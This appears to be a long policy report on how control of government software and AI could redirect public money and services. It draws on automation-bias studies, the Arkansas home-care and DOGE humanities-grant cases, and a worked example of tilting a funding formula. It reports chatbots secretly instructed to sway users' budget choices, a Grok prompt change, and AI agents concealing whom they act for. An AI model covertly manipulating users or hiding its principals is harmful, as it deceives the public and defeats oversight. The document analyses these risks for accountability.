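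How often an officer departs from the draft depends partly on how much work that takes. Suppose an officer must clear 30 files in an eight-hour day. Accepting a draft takes two minutes, while rejecting one takes an hour because the officer must read the whole application and write a new letter. The officer can then reject at most seven drafts a day, however many are wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions from an AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable views of AI.

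Managers and designers can change how much effort it takes an official to override the system without changing the model. For example, they might require a written justification for every override and none for an approval. This rule makes approving easier than overriding, even if the agency has an honest reason for it, such as wanting to learn from its officers' disagreements.

### How often people accept bad advice

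Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for it among 236 US Army cadets at West Point and 702 people of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other group.

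Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI probably explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. Skill may also explain some of it, since people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. The two surveys also took place three years apart, in 2025 and 2022. If skill makes reviewers less likely to defer to software, that effect could fade in an office where software has done the work for years.

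In an experiment reported by the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a system built to be fair or one that discriminated. Despite their professional experience, they followed both systems' recommendations equally often, in about 55% of cases. This may be because a biased recommendation can look ordinary to someone who sees one case at a time.

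Other research is more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites an experiment in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but also several studies in which people often overrode such tools. The 70% figure is hard to interpret because judges may have good reasons to agree with a sound recommendation.

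Measuring accuracy can also miss part of the effect. How well a reviewer tells strong cases from weak ones is separate from how much evidence the reviewer demands before saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing people a recommendation changed how much evidence they demanded but not their accuracy. An officer in the ministry could likewise make as many mistakes as before, but with most of them now harming borderline firms, and an audit that reported only the error rate would not detect the change.

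The experiments suggest that officials catch much bad advice but not all of it, and someone can tilt a programme without controlling every case. Suppose the ministry's software wrongly recommended refusing grants to 600 firms, and its officers accepted wrong advice as often as the public did in the aircraft test. About 110 firms would lose their grants. The officers would override the software about 490 times, each time to approve a firm it had recommended refusing. That pattern should alert somebody, provided that the agency counts overrides and the person who reads the count is not part of the scheme.

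### Advice on questions without a right answer

Officials have less to check advice against when dividing a city budget than when judging whether an aircraft is hostile, because there is no correct share for schools. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American Democrats and Republicans to act as a mayor dividing spare funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants submitted a first split to a chatbot, exchanged at least three messages with it and then made a final choice. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to take liberal or conservative positions.

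Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. All four changes from participants' first splits differed significantly from the changes among people who used a neutral chatbot.

Participants who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those who did not, while those who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. Warning people may work better. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less after researchers led them to believe it was biased against their party. But a government that biased its own chatbot would probably not warn its staff.

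None of the 299 participants was an official, nobody lost money, and the model, GPT-3.5, is old. A real budget also involves many more people. Still, Fisher and colleagues created the bias by adding a short text to each message, the same kind of change that someone at xAI made to Grok in May 2025. The bias shifted people away from the position their own party would be expected to favour.

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini dominate in the public sector, largely because staff adopted them on their own. Frontline staff used these tools at least as much as other staff but knew less about the rules for using them. The respondents came from an online panel and may be more comfortable with digital tools than most public employees. If the pattern holds more widely, a change at one company could affect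 work in many ministries that never signed a contract with it.

It is also hard to find out what officials ask chatbots. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for an hour or two a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information law, the ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his capacity as minister.

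### When a label settles the matter

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a much simpler system, and thousands of families suffered even though people approved the decisions. The tax authority's model gave applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials received no information about why a score was high. They could search the file for a problem, but they could not judge whether the score was mistaken. The authority later refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it had labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault.

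Officials can also learn to distrust such systems. Shortly after the scandal, researchers tested 1,345 civil servants and found no automation bias, perhaps because the scandal had just given them a strong reason to doubt algorithms.

Human review also costs money, and some agencies have less to spend. On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department lacked the staff and contract support after cutbacks. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us". He was speaking about IT work, such as networks and their monitoring, and did not mention farm payments or benefit claims. He would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges, continuous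 monitoring and a sound framework for managing risk. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop.

The remark shows how review can end without anyone intending to weaken a safeguard. An agency loses staff for an unrelated reason, the remaining staff can't keep up, and the agency comes to see review as an extra it can't staff. The remark does not show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions about citizens.

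In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) treat automation as a form of delegation, in which a government hands a task to an agent it cannot fully check. They argue that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs limit the government's ability to return the task to people. They also ran a survey experiment in Britain using short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Stressing the efficiency of AI raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control, while mentioning the risks of delegation sharply lowered both.

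### What goes when officials go

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) identifies four structural risks of replacing American officials with AI: less resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders, less exposure of scandals, coordinated action too fast for the courts to keep up with, and acts that nobody can trace to the government.

Officials resist unlawful orders partly because of their incentives. American law protects officials who refuse to break it, and those who obey an unlawful order may face prosecution under a later president. Many also have their own moral limits. These reasons don't apply to software, so someone has to build refusal into it. O'Keefe and colleagues expect developers to optimise government AI for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

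Claude has refused some requests from government users, which complicates that prediction, although Anthropic rather than the law decided what Claude would refuse. Some scholars propose training AI to refuse unlawful orders specifically.

Replacing officials with AI could make government wrongdoing harder to expose, because fewer people would witness it. People inside the government revealed the My Lai massacre, the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison and the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013. Developers will have to build government AI to keep secrets, and officials who realise this may give it their most controversial tasks. Some people will still know, since somebody has to write the instructions, but a smaller group is less likely to include a whistleblower. The software may keep a fuller log than any clerk could, but the log will help expose wrongdoing only if someone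 outside the scheme can read it.

When human officials take months to carry out a policy, a judge has time to block it before it does much harm. If software cancels 50,000 permits overnight, the holders can only seek a remedy afterwards, and damages are hard to win from the federal government. Online acts are also harder to trace to the government when an AI agent carries them out, because the agent need not reveal whom it works for. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of hacking a rival politician.

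These are arguments about what could happen, and the three scholars present them as a research agenda. They accept that some automation would improve public administration.

Officials also differ in their moral outlooks, and *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) draws on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's argument that this variety helps keep a state stable. A strict officer and a lenient one correct each other, and in a mixed office somebody is likely to question a strange instruction. If one model replaces them all, its reading of a vague rule applies to every case at once. Uniformity does have advantages. The Dutch students, for example, no longer faced an officer's prejudices. But if the model's reading is wrong or corrupt, there is no colleague with a different view to question it.

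Consistent enforcement can change what a law does. Rozenshtein points out that legislators often set harsh penalties on the assumption that agencies will pursue only the serious cases. If software detects and penalises every minor breach, the law becomes much harsher without legislators having voted for the change.

### A president's preferences in every office

Rozenshtein argues that the main limit on American presidents has been practical rather than legal. One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Even a president who loves detail has personal views on perhaps only 20 or 30 big issues, and officials the president will never meet settle the rest. They may stall an order, misread it or not know what the president wants.

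AI could remove this limit. The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, giving recent statements more weight. Agencies would run their memos and proposed rules through it to check whether they fitted the president's priorities. The model could then supply a presidential "opinion" on matters the president had never considered, such as wetland permits or the labelling of organic food. To keep the model from drifting from the president's views, staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model.

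In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith discusses this idea with Rozenshtein, who compares the model to an oracle that officials must consult before they act. Rozenshtein also describes a more direct version that he says would not be "rocket science". Software would score every asylum application, and the White House would lower the scores to refuse everyone or raise them to admit nearly everyone.

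The closest thing to a precedent is a crude effort from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency asked federal employees to list what they had done that week and reportedly set up one of Meta's open models to assess the answers. Rozenshtein treats this as a working example in his lecture, but he told Goldsmith he did not know how far the effort had got.

Goldsmith thinks a president's preferences may be too unstable for a model to learn. He mentions an American attack on a boat near Venezuela in September 2025, in which a commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he would not have wanted. He also asks what would happen to deliberation, which can bring out facts the president did not know. He thinks a sensible president might prefer to train the models on trusted experts in each department. He is very sceptical that the US government could build any of this within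 three to five years.

Rozenshtein answers that the model only has to represent the president better than the current chain of subordinates does. He expects the model to matter least in famous cases like the boat strike, where the president's closest aides are already involved, and most in obscure offices that no political appointee watches. He also settles for arguing that even a 10% more powerful president would be a very big change, which is much easier to defend than a claim of perfect control.

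If the president has no view on an obscure matter such as wetland permits, the model's answer is a guess that depends on which speeches its builders included and how they weighted them. A president who reviews a few dozen decisions a month would rarely notice a bias in the others. So the tool might give more power to the White House staff or the contractor who maintains it than to the president, while every agency assumed its answers reflected the president's wishes.

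In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, expects the bigger change to come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office, which would draw on classified and public data and advise the president directly. DiNapoli warns that a model inclined to please its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government, and asks whether a president who routinely defers to one has abandoned the duties of the office. Whoever chose the model's sources could influence the president's view of the world without controlling any agency.

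### Easier to dismiss, easier to replace

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* now lets the president dismiss the heads of expert agencies, but it affects only a small number of people at the top. Rozenshtein expected this outcome when he spoke to Goldsmith on the day the Court heard the case, and he thought the president's real ability to run the executive branch would still be quite limited.

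A second change, which affects more people, is a new class of career posts for officials whose work influences policy, called Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service, issued the final rule for it in February 2026. Once the president moves a post into the class, its holder can be dismissed at will and loses the usual right of appeal. The office expected the class to include about 50,000 posts, roughly 2% of the federal workforce. The rule forbids loyalty tests, and the administration says the change will make officials answerable for poor work and for obstructing lawful policy.

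Neither change has anything to do with AI. An official who can be dismissed at will can still refuse an order or call a journalist, but doing so is riskier, and the rule applies to the people who would normally write an agency's policies and approve its instructions to software. An agency head who wanted a tilted system would have fewer protected subordinates to get past, as would one who wanted to carry out a lawful policy faster.

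### Whose will the bureaucracy should follow

Many people would welcome all of this. If voters elect a president who promises to restrict asylum or clean up rivers, and unelected officials stall the policy until the next election, those officials have overruled the voters. Goldsmith reminds Rozenshtein that presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to control the bureaucracy, and asks why anyone should talk of dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Schneier and Sanders (2025) fear that a single change to a prompt could redirect a whole welfare programme, but in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* even they accept that automation could in theory let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes quickly.

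The objection is serious because officials can delay a lawful order as easily as an unlawful one, and can do so out of laziness or party loyalty. People who defend bureaucratic resistance under a president they dislike should expect it to continue under one they like.

Rozenshtein replies that the argument relies heavily on the condition "if the AI obeys the law," and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that or whether Congress would insist on it. He also suggests imagining the same power in the hands of the other party. He concedes that the rest of the dispute depends on what one thinks democracy is. Voters elect Congress as well as the president, so statutes also express their will, and a president who uses software to ignore a statute is thwarting voters too.

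Schmitz and Bryson describe the choice as a trade-off between responsiveness and stability. A bureaucracy should carry out what elected representatives decide, but it should also keep the state working from one government to the next, and changes that make it more responsive can make it less stable. A badly run agency can improve in both respects, so automation need not reduce stability at first. The trade-off begins when an agency has no easy improvements left.

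The objection shows that easier presidential control is not in itself capture, but it does not justify every use of that control. In the asylum example, a president might publish an order telling the agency to apply the strictest reading the statute allows, and the agency would set its software to match. This would be democratic control, even if the results were harsh, because applicants could challenge the reading in court, the software would change if they won, and the next president could revoke the order.

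Suppose the instructions also contain an unpublished line that marks down applicants whose lawyers have sued the administration. No statute or order supports it, it serves the administration's own interests, and it will probably outlast any court ruling on the published policy because no judge knows it exists. If the line stays in place, it is capture, even though the same elected president is in charge and most decisions may be the same.

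A model that infers what a president would want is harder to classify. Its criteria come from an elected leader's words, but the leader never decided to apply them to the case and may never have thought about the subject. Even the president may not know what rule the model has inferred unless an accountable official adopts it in writing. Once an official does, a court can review the rule and voters can hold someone responsible for it.

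## How control of a system could redirect money and services

A law rarely settles every decision made between approving a budget and paying recipients. The table lists seven ways someone in control of the software could redirect money or services, and how a typical statute treats each one.

| Lever | What the law usually fixes | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility test | Who qualifies, often in general terms | How to measure a vague term, and what counts as proof |
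| Formula weights | Which factors count, and sometimes how much | Any weights the statute omits, and the source and year of the data |
| Order of the queue | Deadlines, and sometimes groups that come first | Who comes next, and how easy it is to get through |
| Fraud flags | What fraud is, and the right to a hearing | Which patterns arouse suspicion |
| Audit selection | The auditors' powers and the penalties | Whom to audit |
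| Contract and grant review | The criteria, and which official decides | How to score the criteria, and what reviewers read |
| Timing of payment | The sum owed, and sometimes a due date | Extra checks and requests for documents |

Agencies generally have to write down an eligibility test or a formula, because it applies to everybody in the programme. A queue can keep money from people who plainly qualify without changing those rules. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes people in Missouri who sought food aid but could not reach anyone by phone. One man called about ten times in early 2023 for help with his renewal forms, but long waits and the language prompts in the main menu kept him from getting it. He got his interview and his benefits after he joined a lawsuit. The department failed to register one woman's first application. She applied again and called several times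 a week for an interview, and more than once she spent over two hours on hold.

An official who wanted to spend less on food aid could get much the same result by understaffing a phone line, though none of this implies that anyone designed the telephone system to save money. The Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* quotes Virginia Eubanks, who wrote *Automating Inequality*. She says many American programmes assume "that their first job is diversion" and put up barriers that people in need can't get past.

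A fraud flag can stop a payment before anyone has proved fraud. The claimant then has to find old payslips, wait for a hearing and perhaps borrow money in the meantime. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly left welfare recipients to disprove debts that a computer had calculated. Changing how audits are selected can also help people as well as harm them. Suppose a tax office audits 2% of small firms, and a change to its risk score cuts the rate to 1% in one industry. The firms in that industry owe the same tax as before, but they can cheat with less risk of being caught, and they have no reason to complain about the change.

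In contract and grant review, a law may tell an agency to fund "high quality" work and let the agency decide what that means. The scoring guide or the instructions to a model then define the term.

A late payment can harm a small organisation almost as much as a refusal, because the organisation still has to pay its staff while it waits. In 2025 the Trump administration froze thousands of grants under two Biden-era laws, the Inflation Reduction Act and the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*, reports that an appeals court ruled against the freeze on 7 August 2026 but held that agencies could not be forced to pay the grants. The freeze was public and affected so many recipients that it was bound to end up in court. Software could delay payments less visibly by sending selected files back for one more document.

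### Moving $40 million with two numbers

Suppose a government divides $1 billion a year between two regions, using a score that weighs need at 0.7 and readiness to start work at 0.3. Region A has 60% of the country's need and 40% of its readiness, and Region B has the rest. Region A's share is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 40%, or 54%, which is $540 million. If somebody changes both weights to 0.5 without a vote in the legislature, Region A's share falls to 50%, or $500 million, and Region B gains $40 million a year.

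The change in a region's funding equals the size of the fund times the change in the weight times the gap between the region's share of need and its share of readiness. For Region A, that is $1 billion × 0.2 × 0.2, or $40 million. Changing the weight on need from 0.70 to 0.69 would move only $2 million. If Region A had the same share of need and readiness, changing the weights would not affect its funding. So anyone who has the regional figures when choosing the weights can work out which regions will gain.

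Changing how the data are defined could also redirect money. For example, "readiness" might mean the number of projects with planning permission, and a new definition might count only those that also have local funding. If that reduced Region A's share of readiness from 40% to 30%, the region would get $510 million under the original weights, $30 million less than before. If a language model ranked the applications after being told to "consider need and readiness", there might be no written weights to check.

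Whether the change to equal weights is lawful depends first on the statute. If the statute sets the weights at 0.7 and 0.3, only the legislature can change them. If it requires the agency to distribute the money "primarily" according to need, equal weights would violate it. If it only names the two factors, the agency can normally choose the weights, as long as the right official decides, follows any required procedure for consulting the public, and gives a reason connected with the programme's purpose. A good reason might be that regions without ready projects had left money unspent for years. If the agency has already published the 0.7 weight in a binding rule, it must amend that rule first.

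An agency that is free to choose the weights still can't choose them for any reason it likes. Suppose officials picked equal weights because Region B had voted for the governing party, then wrote a memo that gave unspent money as the reason. The numbers would be the same as in the lawful case, so a court would need evidence of the officials' motive to tell the two apart. Keeping the weights in place for that partisan reason would be capture.

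### What favouritism already moves without AI

Politicians have long steered public money without advanced software. In *The President and the Distribution of Federal Spending* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked almost every American domestic programme over 24 years. They compared the same districts at different times, which controls for lasting differences between them, such as poverty. A district received about 4 to 5% more federal money when its member of Congress belonged to the president's party.

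On Region A's $540 million, 4 to 5% would be roughly $22 million to $27 million. The change of weights in the example moves more than that, but the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because the American figure averages over many programmes, including some that a president can barely influence. A hidden tilt of a few per cent would move a lot of money, and it would be about as large as the tilt that ordinary politics already produces.

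*Award of Funding under the Community Sport Infrastructure Program* (2020), a report by Australia's National Audit Office, examined A$100 million in sports grants that the government gave out in three rounds before the 2019 election. A public agency, Sport Australia, scored the applications on merit, while the sports minister's office ran its own selection. The agency had not recommended 41% of the projects the minister approved in the first round, or 73% of those approved in the third. The auditors concluded that the awards reflected the minister's office's focus on marginal seats that the governing coalition held and on other seats it wanted to win.

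The auditors could measure the favouritism because the merit scores were separate from the minister's choices. If the minister's office had controlled the scoring, it could have given more weight to some factor that was common in the marginal seats. The awards would then have matched the scores without the minister overruling anybody. An auditor would have had to question the scoring itself, which is much harder than comparing the awards with the scores.

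### New York's fire stations

One of the earliest disputes over whether a computer model had hidden a political choice was about fire stations. In 1968, the New York City Fire Department began working with the New York City-Rand Institute, an offshoot of the RAND Corporation, to cope with a steep rise in demand. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* describes their efforts to determine how many fire companies the city needed, where to put them, and how many to send to an alarm before anyone knew how serious it was. In November 1972, the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others. In areas with many fires, it also started sending fewer companies at first to alarms that seemed less serious.

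The city cut 35 fire companies between 1972 and 1975, according to the trade magazine Fire Engineering (2012). In 1975 it also reduced engine crews from five firefighters to four and ladder crews from six to five. Fires destroyed much of the South Bronx in the 1970s. One neighbourhood there had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980, according to New Politics' *The Fires Next Time*.

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, who studied the closures for years, found that the city had generally removed fire companies from the areas with the most fires. *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (Wallace and Wallace, 1983) argues that RAND's recommended cuts started an epidemic of fires that spread from district to district. It adds that the city made most of these cuts before its fiscal crisis, so the crisis can't be the whole explanation. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017)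 connects the closures with the idea of withdrawing services from poor neighbourhoods so that people would leave. New Politics likewise says that officials had advocated abandoning whole neighbourhoods before they closed stations in Black and Latino areas that were burning.

The journalist Joe Flood's book *The Fires* is more ambiguous about officials' intentions. According to the summary by its publisher, Penguin Random House, fires displaced more than 600,000 people because the city intentionally withdrew fire protection from its poorest neighbourhoods on the basis of RAND's models. But the book's subtitle attributes the fires to "a computer formula, big ideas, and the best of intentions", which suggests that officials meant to remove the stations but did not intend the neighbourhoods to burn.

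The modellers rejected the criticism. In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues (1980) complained that the Wallaces had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years, and that their critique did not address the paper it was supposed to answer. Green and Kolesar later presented the modelling work as a success that had changed policing and firefighting in New York and that many other cities had copied. Kolesar had also co-written the 1980 reply.

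Both sides agree that the city closed fire stations and that RAND's analysis played a part. They disagree about how much of the burning the closures caused. Demand for fire services was already rising sharply before the first closures, so the closures can't explain all of the increase, and the city might have lost those buildings anyway. But removing fire companies from the busiest areas could plausibly have let fires get out of control.

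Politics could have influenced the closures through the choice of what to measure. If a model measures how quickly the next-nearest company could arrive, a crowded district with stations close together seems to have some to spare, even if all its companies are out fighting fires. Officials could also have carried out the recommendations that hurt poor districts and shelved those that would have angered influential ones. Or they could have already wanted the closures and used the model to justify them. The list of closed stations fits all three explanations, so only the officials' correspondence and the successive versions of the analysis could show which is right.

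### Home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas case is better documented because residents sued. The state's ARChoices programme pays for help at home with tasks such as washing and dressing, so that disabled and frail older people can stay out of institutions. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. A state nurse used to judge how much help each person needed. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services switched to an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which calculated each person's weekly hours of help from an assessment.

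The department had a respectable reason for the change. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, the federal Medicaid agency approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool to allocate hours. But the effects were severe. The programme had about 8,800 participants, according to the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, Smith (2022) wrote for a federal appeals court that almost half of participants had their services reduced after the switch.

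Seven of them sued in January 2017. They alleged that the algorithm had cut attendant-care hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, a summary of the state supreme court's first ruling in the case. No court confirmed that figure. A judge temporarily stopped the department from cutting the seven plaintiffs' hours, and the supreme court upheld the order.

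The decisive ruling, on 14 May 2018, concerned how the department had adopted the algorithm. State law requires agencies to notify the public of proposed rules so that people can comment. The department's notice had not explained the nature or significance of the change to the assessment method, so the judge barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone in Arkansas until it had adopted the rule properly.

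The department responded with an emergency rule, and the judge held the department in contempt. The state supreme court overturned the contempt order, although a dissenting judge, Kemp, thought the department had got round the ban "by running to the legislature". A permanent rule took effect on 1 October 2018, less than five months after the ban. The lower court lifted the ban after finding that the department had made this rule correctly. Womack (2019), in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, dismissed the department's appeal because there was nothing left to decide.

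So the ruling forced the state to announce a change it had made with hardly any explanation, but it did not set the number of hours of care anyone should get. Similarly, in the weighting example, a court that struck down equal weights for lack of consultation would leave the agency free to consult and then adopt them.

The problems continued after Arkansas moved in January 2019 to a system in which nurses from a private company, Optum, ask set questions and an algorithm sorts people into tiers. Three people who had been getting 30 to 33 hours of care a week sued after the new system reduced care for two of them and ended it for the third. The law entitles people who appeal in time to keep their care until a hearing, and all three had asked to do so. The state stopped their care anyway for two to three months, which it later called a mistake, and restored it once they sued or a lawyer got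 in touch. The plaintiffs said the same thing had happened to at least 30 others, and that the department's computers were set to cut services no later than the tenth day after a notice. The appeals court allowed the case to proceed. If the plaintiffs are right about the computers, one setting denied people a protection that the regulations still gave them.

These rulings don't suggest that anyone had captured the system, but they show how large an effect a change to it can have. One change of method reduced services for nearly half of a programme's members, and the first ruling against the change that applied to everyone came more than two years later.

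### The humanities grants

The best-documented use of a general AI model to redirect public money took place in April 2025. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a chatbot to help end more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities, which supports scholars, museums and archives. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, reconstructs the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

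Congress gave the endowment's chair the power to award these grants. Except for small grants, the chair normally has to wait for advice from a council of private citizens before deciding on an application, which outside experts and staff have already reviewed. The endowment hardly ever terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could remember only "a couple" of terminations in about twenty years, where the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

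In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. The endowment's staff rated the grants made since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection with DEI and related topics. The two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before that year.

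Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and had put some of the grants on a list called "Craziest Grants". For each grant that the endowment's staff had rated as unconnected with DEI, he then gave ChatGPT the short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It had to answer yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

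The chatbot often gave absurd answers, finding DEI in the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra and an edition of ancient Roman laws. McMahon suspects it may have inferred which answer Fox wanted. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since "at all" sets a very low threshold and almost any humanities project has something to do with people or culture.

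Michael McDonald, the acting chair, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he objected by email that the reasons given for ending some grants showed no connection with DEI. He said those grants should continue, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the endowment about three weeks after the first meeting.

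McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the terminations were unlawful for three reasons. They punished viewpoints, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. They classified projects by characteristics such as race and sex, which violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had no authority from Congress to end any grant. The statute lists work on minority and tribal cultures among the things the endowment may fund, but DOGE treated such work as a disqualification.

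The government defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce discretionary spending, as WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports. It also argued that any classification of the grants by viewpoint was ChatGPT's work. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE picked the tool and wrote the question, and the government could not name one case in which Fox disagreed with an answer and spared the grant.

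Most of the grants would probably have been ended whatever the chatbot's output. DOGE ended 1,057 grants on the ground that they related to DEI, but it also ended several hundred that it had not labelled that way, and it spared only about 40 of the Biden-era grants. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". But the chatbot gave two people without relevant expertise a written reason for each of about a thousand decisions within days. The reasons were bad, but they were specific to each grant and resembled the product of a review.

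The judge found that people outside the endowment took control of its decisions and applied criteria that were not in its statute. That matches most of the definition of capture. It is less clear whether their control was lasting, because a court had suspended the terminations by August 2025 and has now declared them void. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, so a higher court may still rule differently.

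The role of ChatGPT nearly stayed out of the court record. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs could demand evidence from the government, McMahon ruled that they had not shown they were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its authority. The government then gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December she ordered it to hand over more. With sworn testimony and about 3,700 more documents in evidence, she ruled that DOGE had acted without authority. The staff had also used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete automatically, and those messages are gone. She found no proof that anyone had meant to hide evidence from the court.

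### What stands in the way

Under appropriations law, an American agency can spend money only on the purposes for which Congress provided it, so someone who controlled a humanities grants system couldn't use it to fund a motorway. They could shift money between recipients within the same purpose, or block payments. The president can't simply leave appropriated money unspent, but many appropriations expire if an agency doesn't commit them by a deadline, so a long enough delay can become a cut. The scholars who sued over the humanities grants also claimed that the administration wanted the money for a sculpture park, the National Garden of American Heroes. If so, the diversion would have stayed inside one agency's budget, where appropriations law is weakest.

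Auditors can compare what a programme did with what its rules required, as the Australian auditors did, but only if somebody has kept the scores. They also usually report after the money has been spent. The Australian report came out in January 2020, eight months after the election that the grants were meant to influence.

Courts can stop a change, and people who lose benefits can sue on several grounds. *How automated benefits determinations violate disabled people’s constitutional due process rights* (2021), by the American disability rights organisation DREDF, lists three arguments lawyers have used against algorithmic cuts. One is that the state failed to explain the cut or to apply any clear standard. Another is that it changed its method without the public notice the law requires. The third is that the cut is so deep that it pushes disabled people into institutions, which federal disability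 law forbids. The first argument has often worked. Smith cites rulings from several states, including Alaska and Idaho, against notices that told people their care was shrinking without saying why.

American courts are also limiting grant terminations, though unevenly. On 16 November 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, leaving in place an order protecting researchers who had lost grants under the president's DEI orders (The Legal 500, *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review*, 2026). Grantees with a free-speech claim can go to an ordinary federal court, while those with only a contract claim must use a separate court for claims against the government. Another appeals court has lifted an injunction against the same orders. In Massachusetts, a judge ruled that a standard clause in grant agreements does not let agencies cancel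 awards because their priorities have changed (Lotshaw, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*, 2026). On 3 December, an appeals court refused to suspend that judgment while the government appeals (Ferrarin, *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations*, 2026).

People who win in court do not always get the money. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters and barred it from giving the funds to anyone else on the basis of the unlawful terminations, but she did not order it to pay at once. She ruled more than a year after the letters went out. By then, some of the scholars had taken leave from teaching because their grants required it, and several scholars' grant periods had ended.

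All these cases started with people who knew they had lost something. The Arkansas plaintiffs were getting fewer hours of care, and the scholars had letters cancelling their grants. A person who never receives a grant, or waits an extra month for one, has much less reason to suspect anything. Even a large loss can be hard to see if the total is growing. Suppose the fund in the weighting example grows from $1 billion to $1.08 billion in the year somebody changes the weights. Region A gets 50% of the larger fund, or $540 million, the same amount as the year before. Under the old weights it would have received about $583 million. Its officials could discover the missing $43 million by redoing the calculation, but only if the agency had published the weights and the data.

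## How software could change rules and shape legislation

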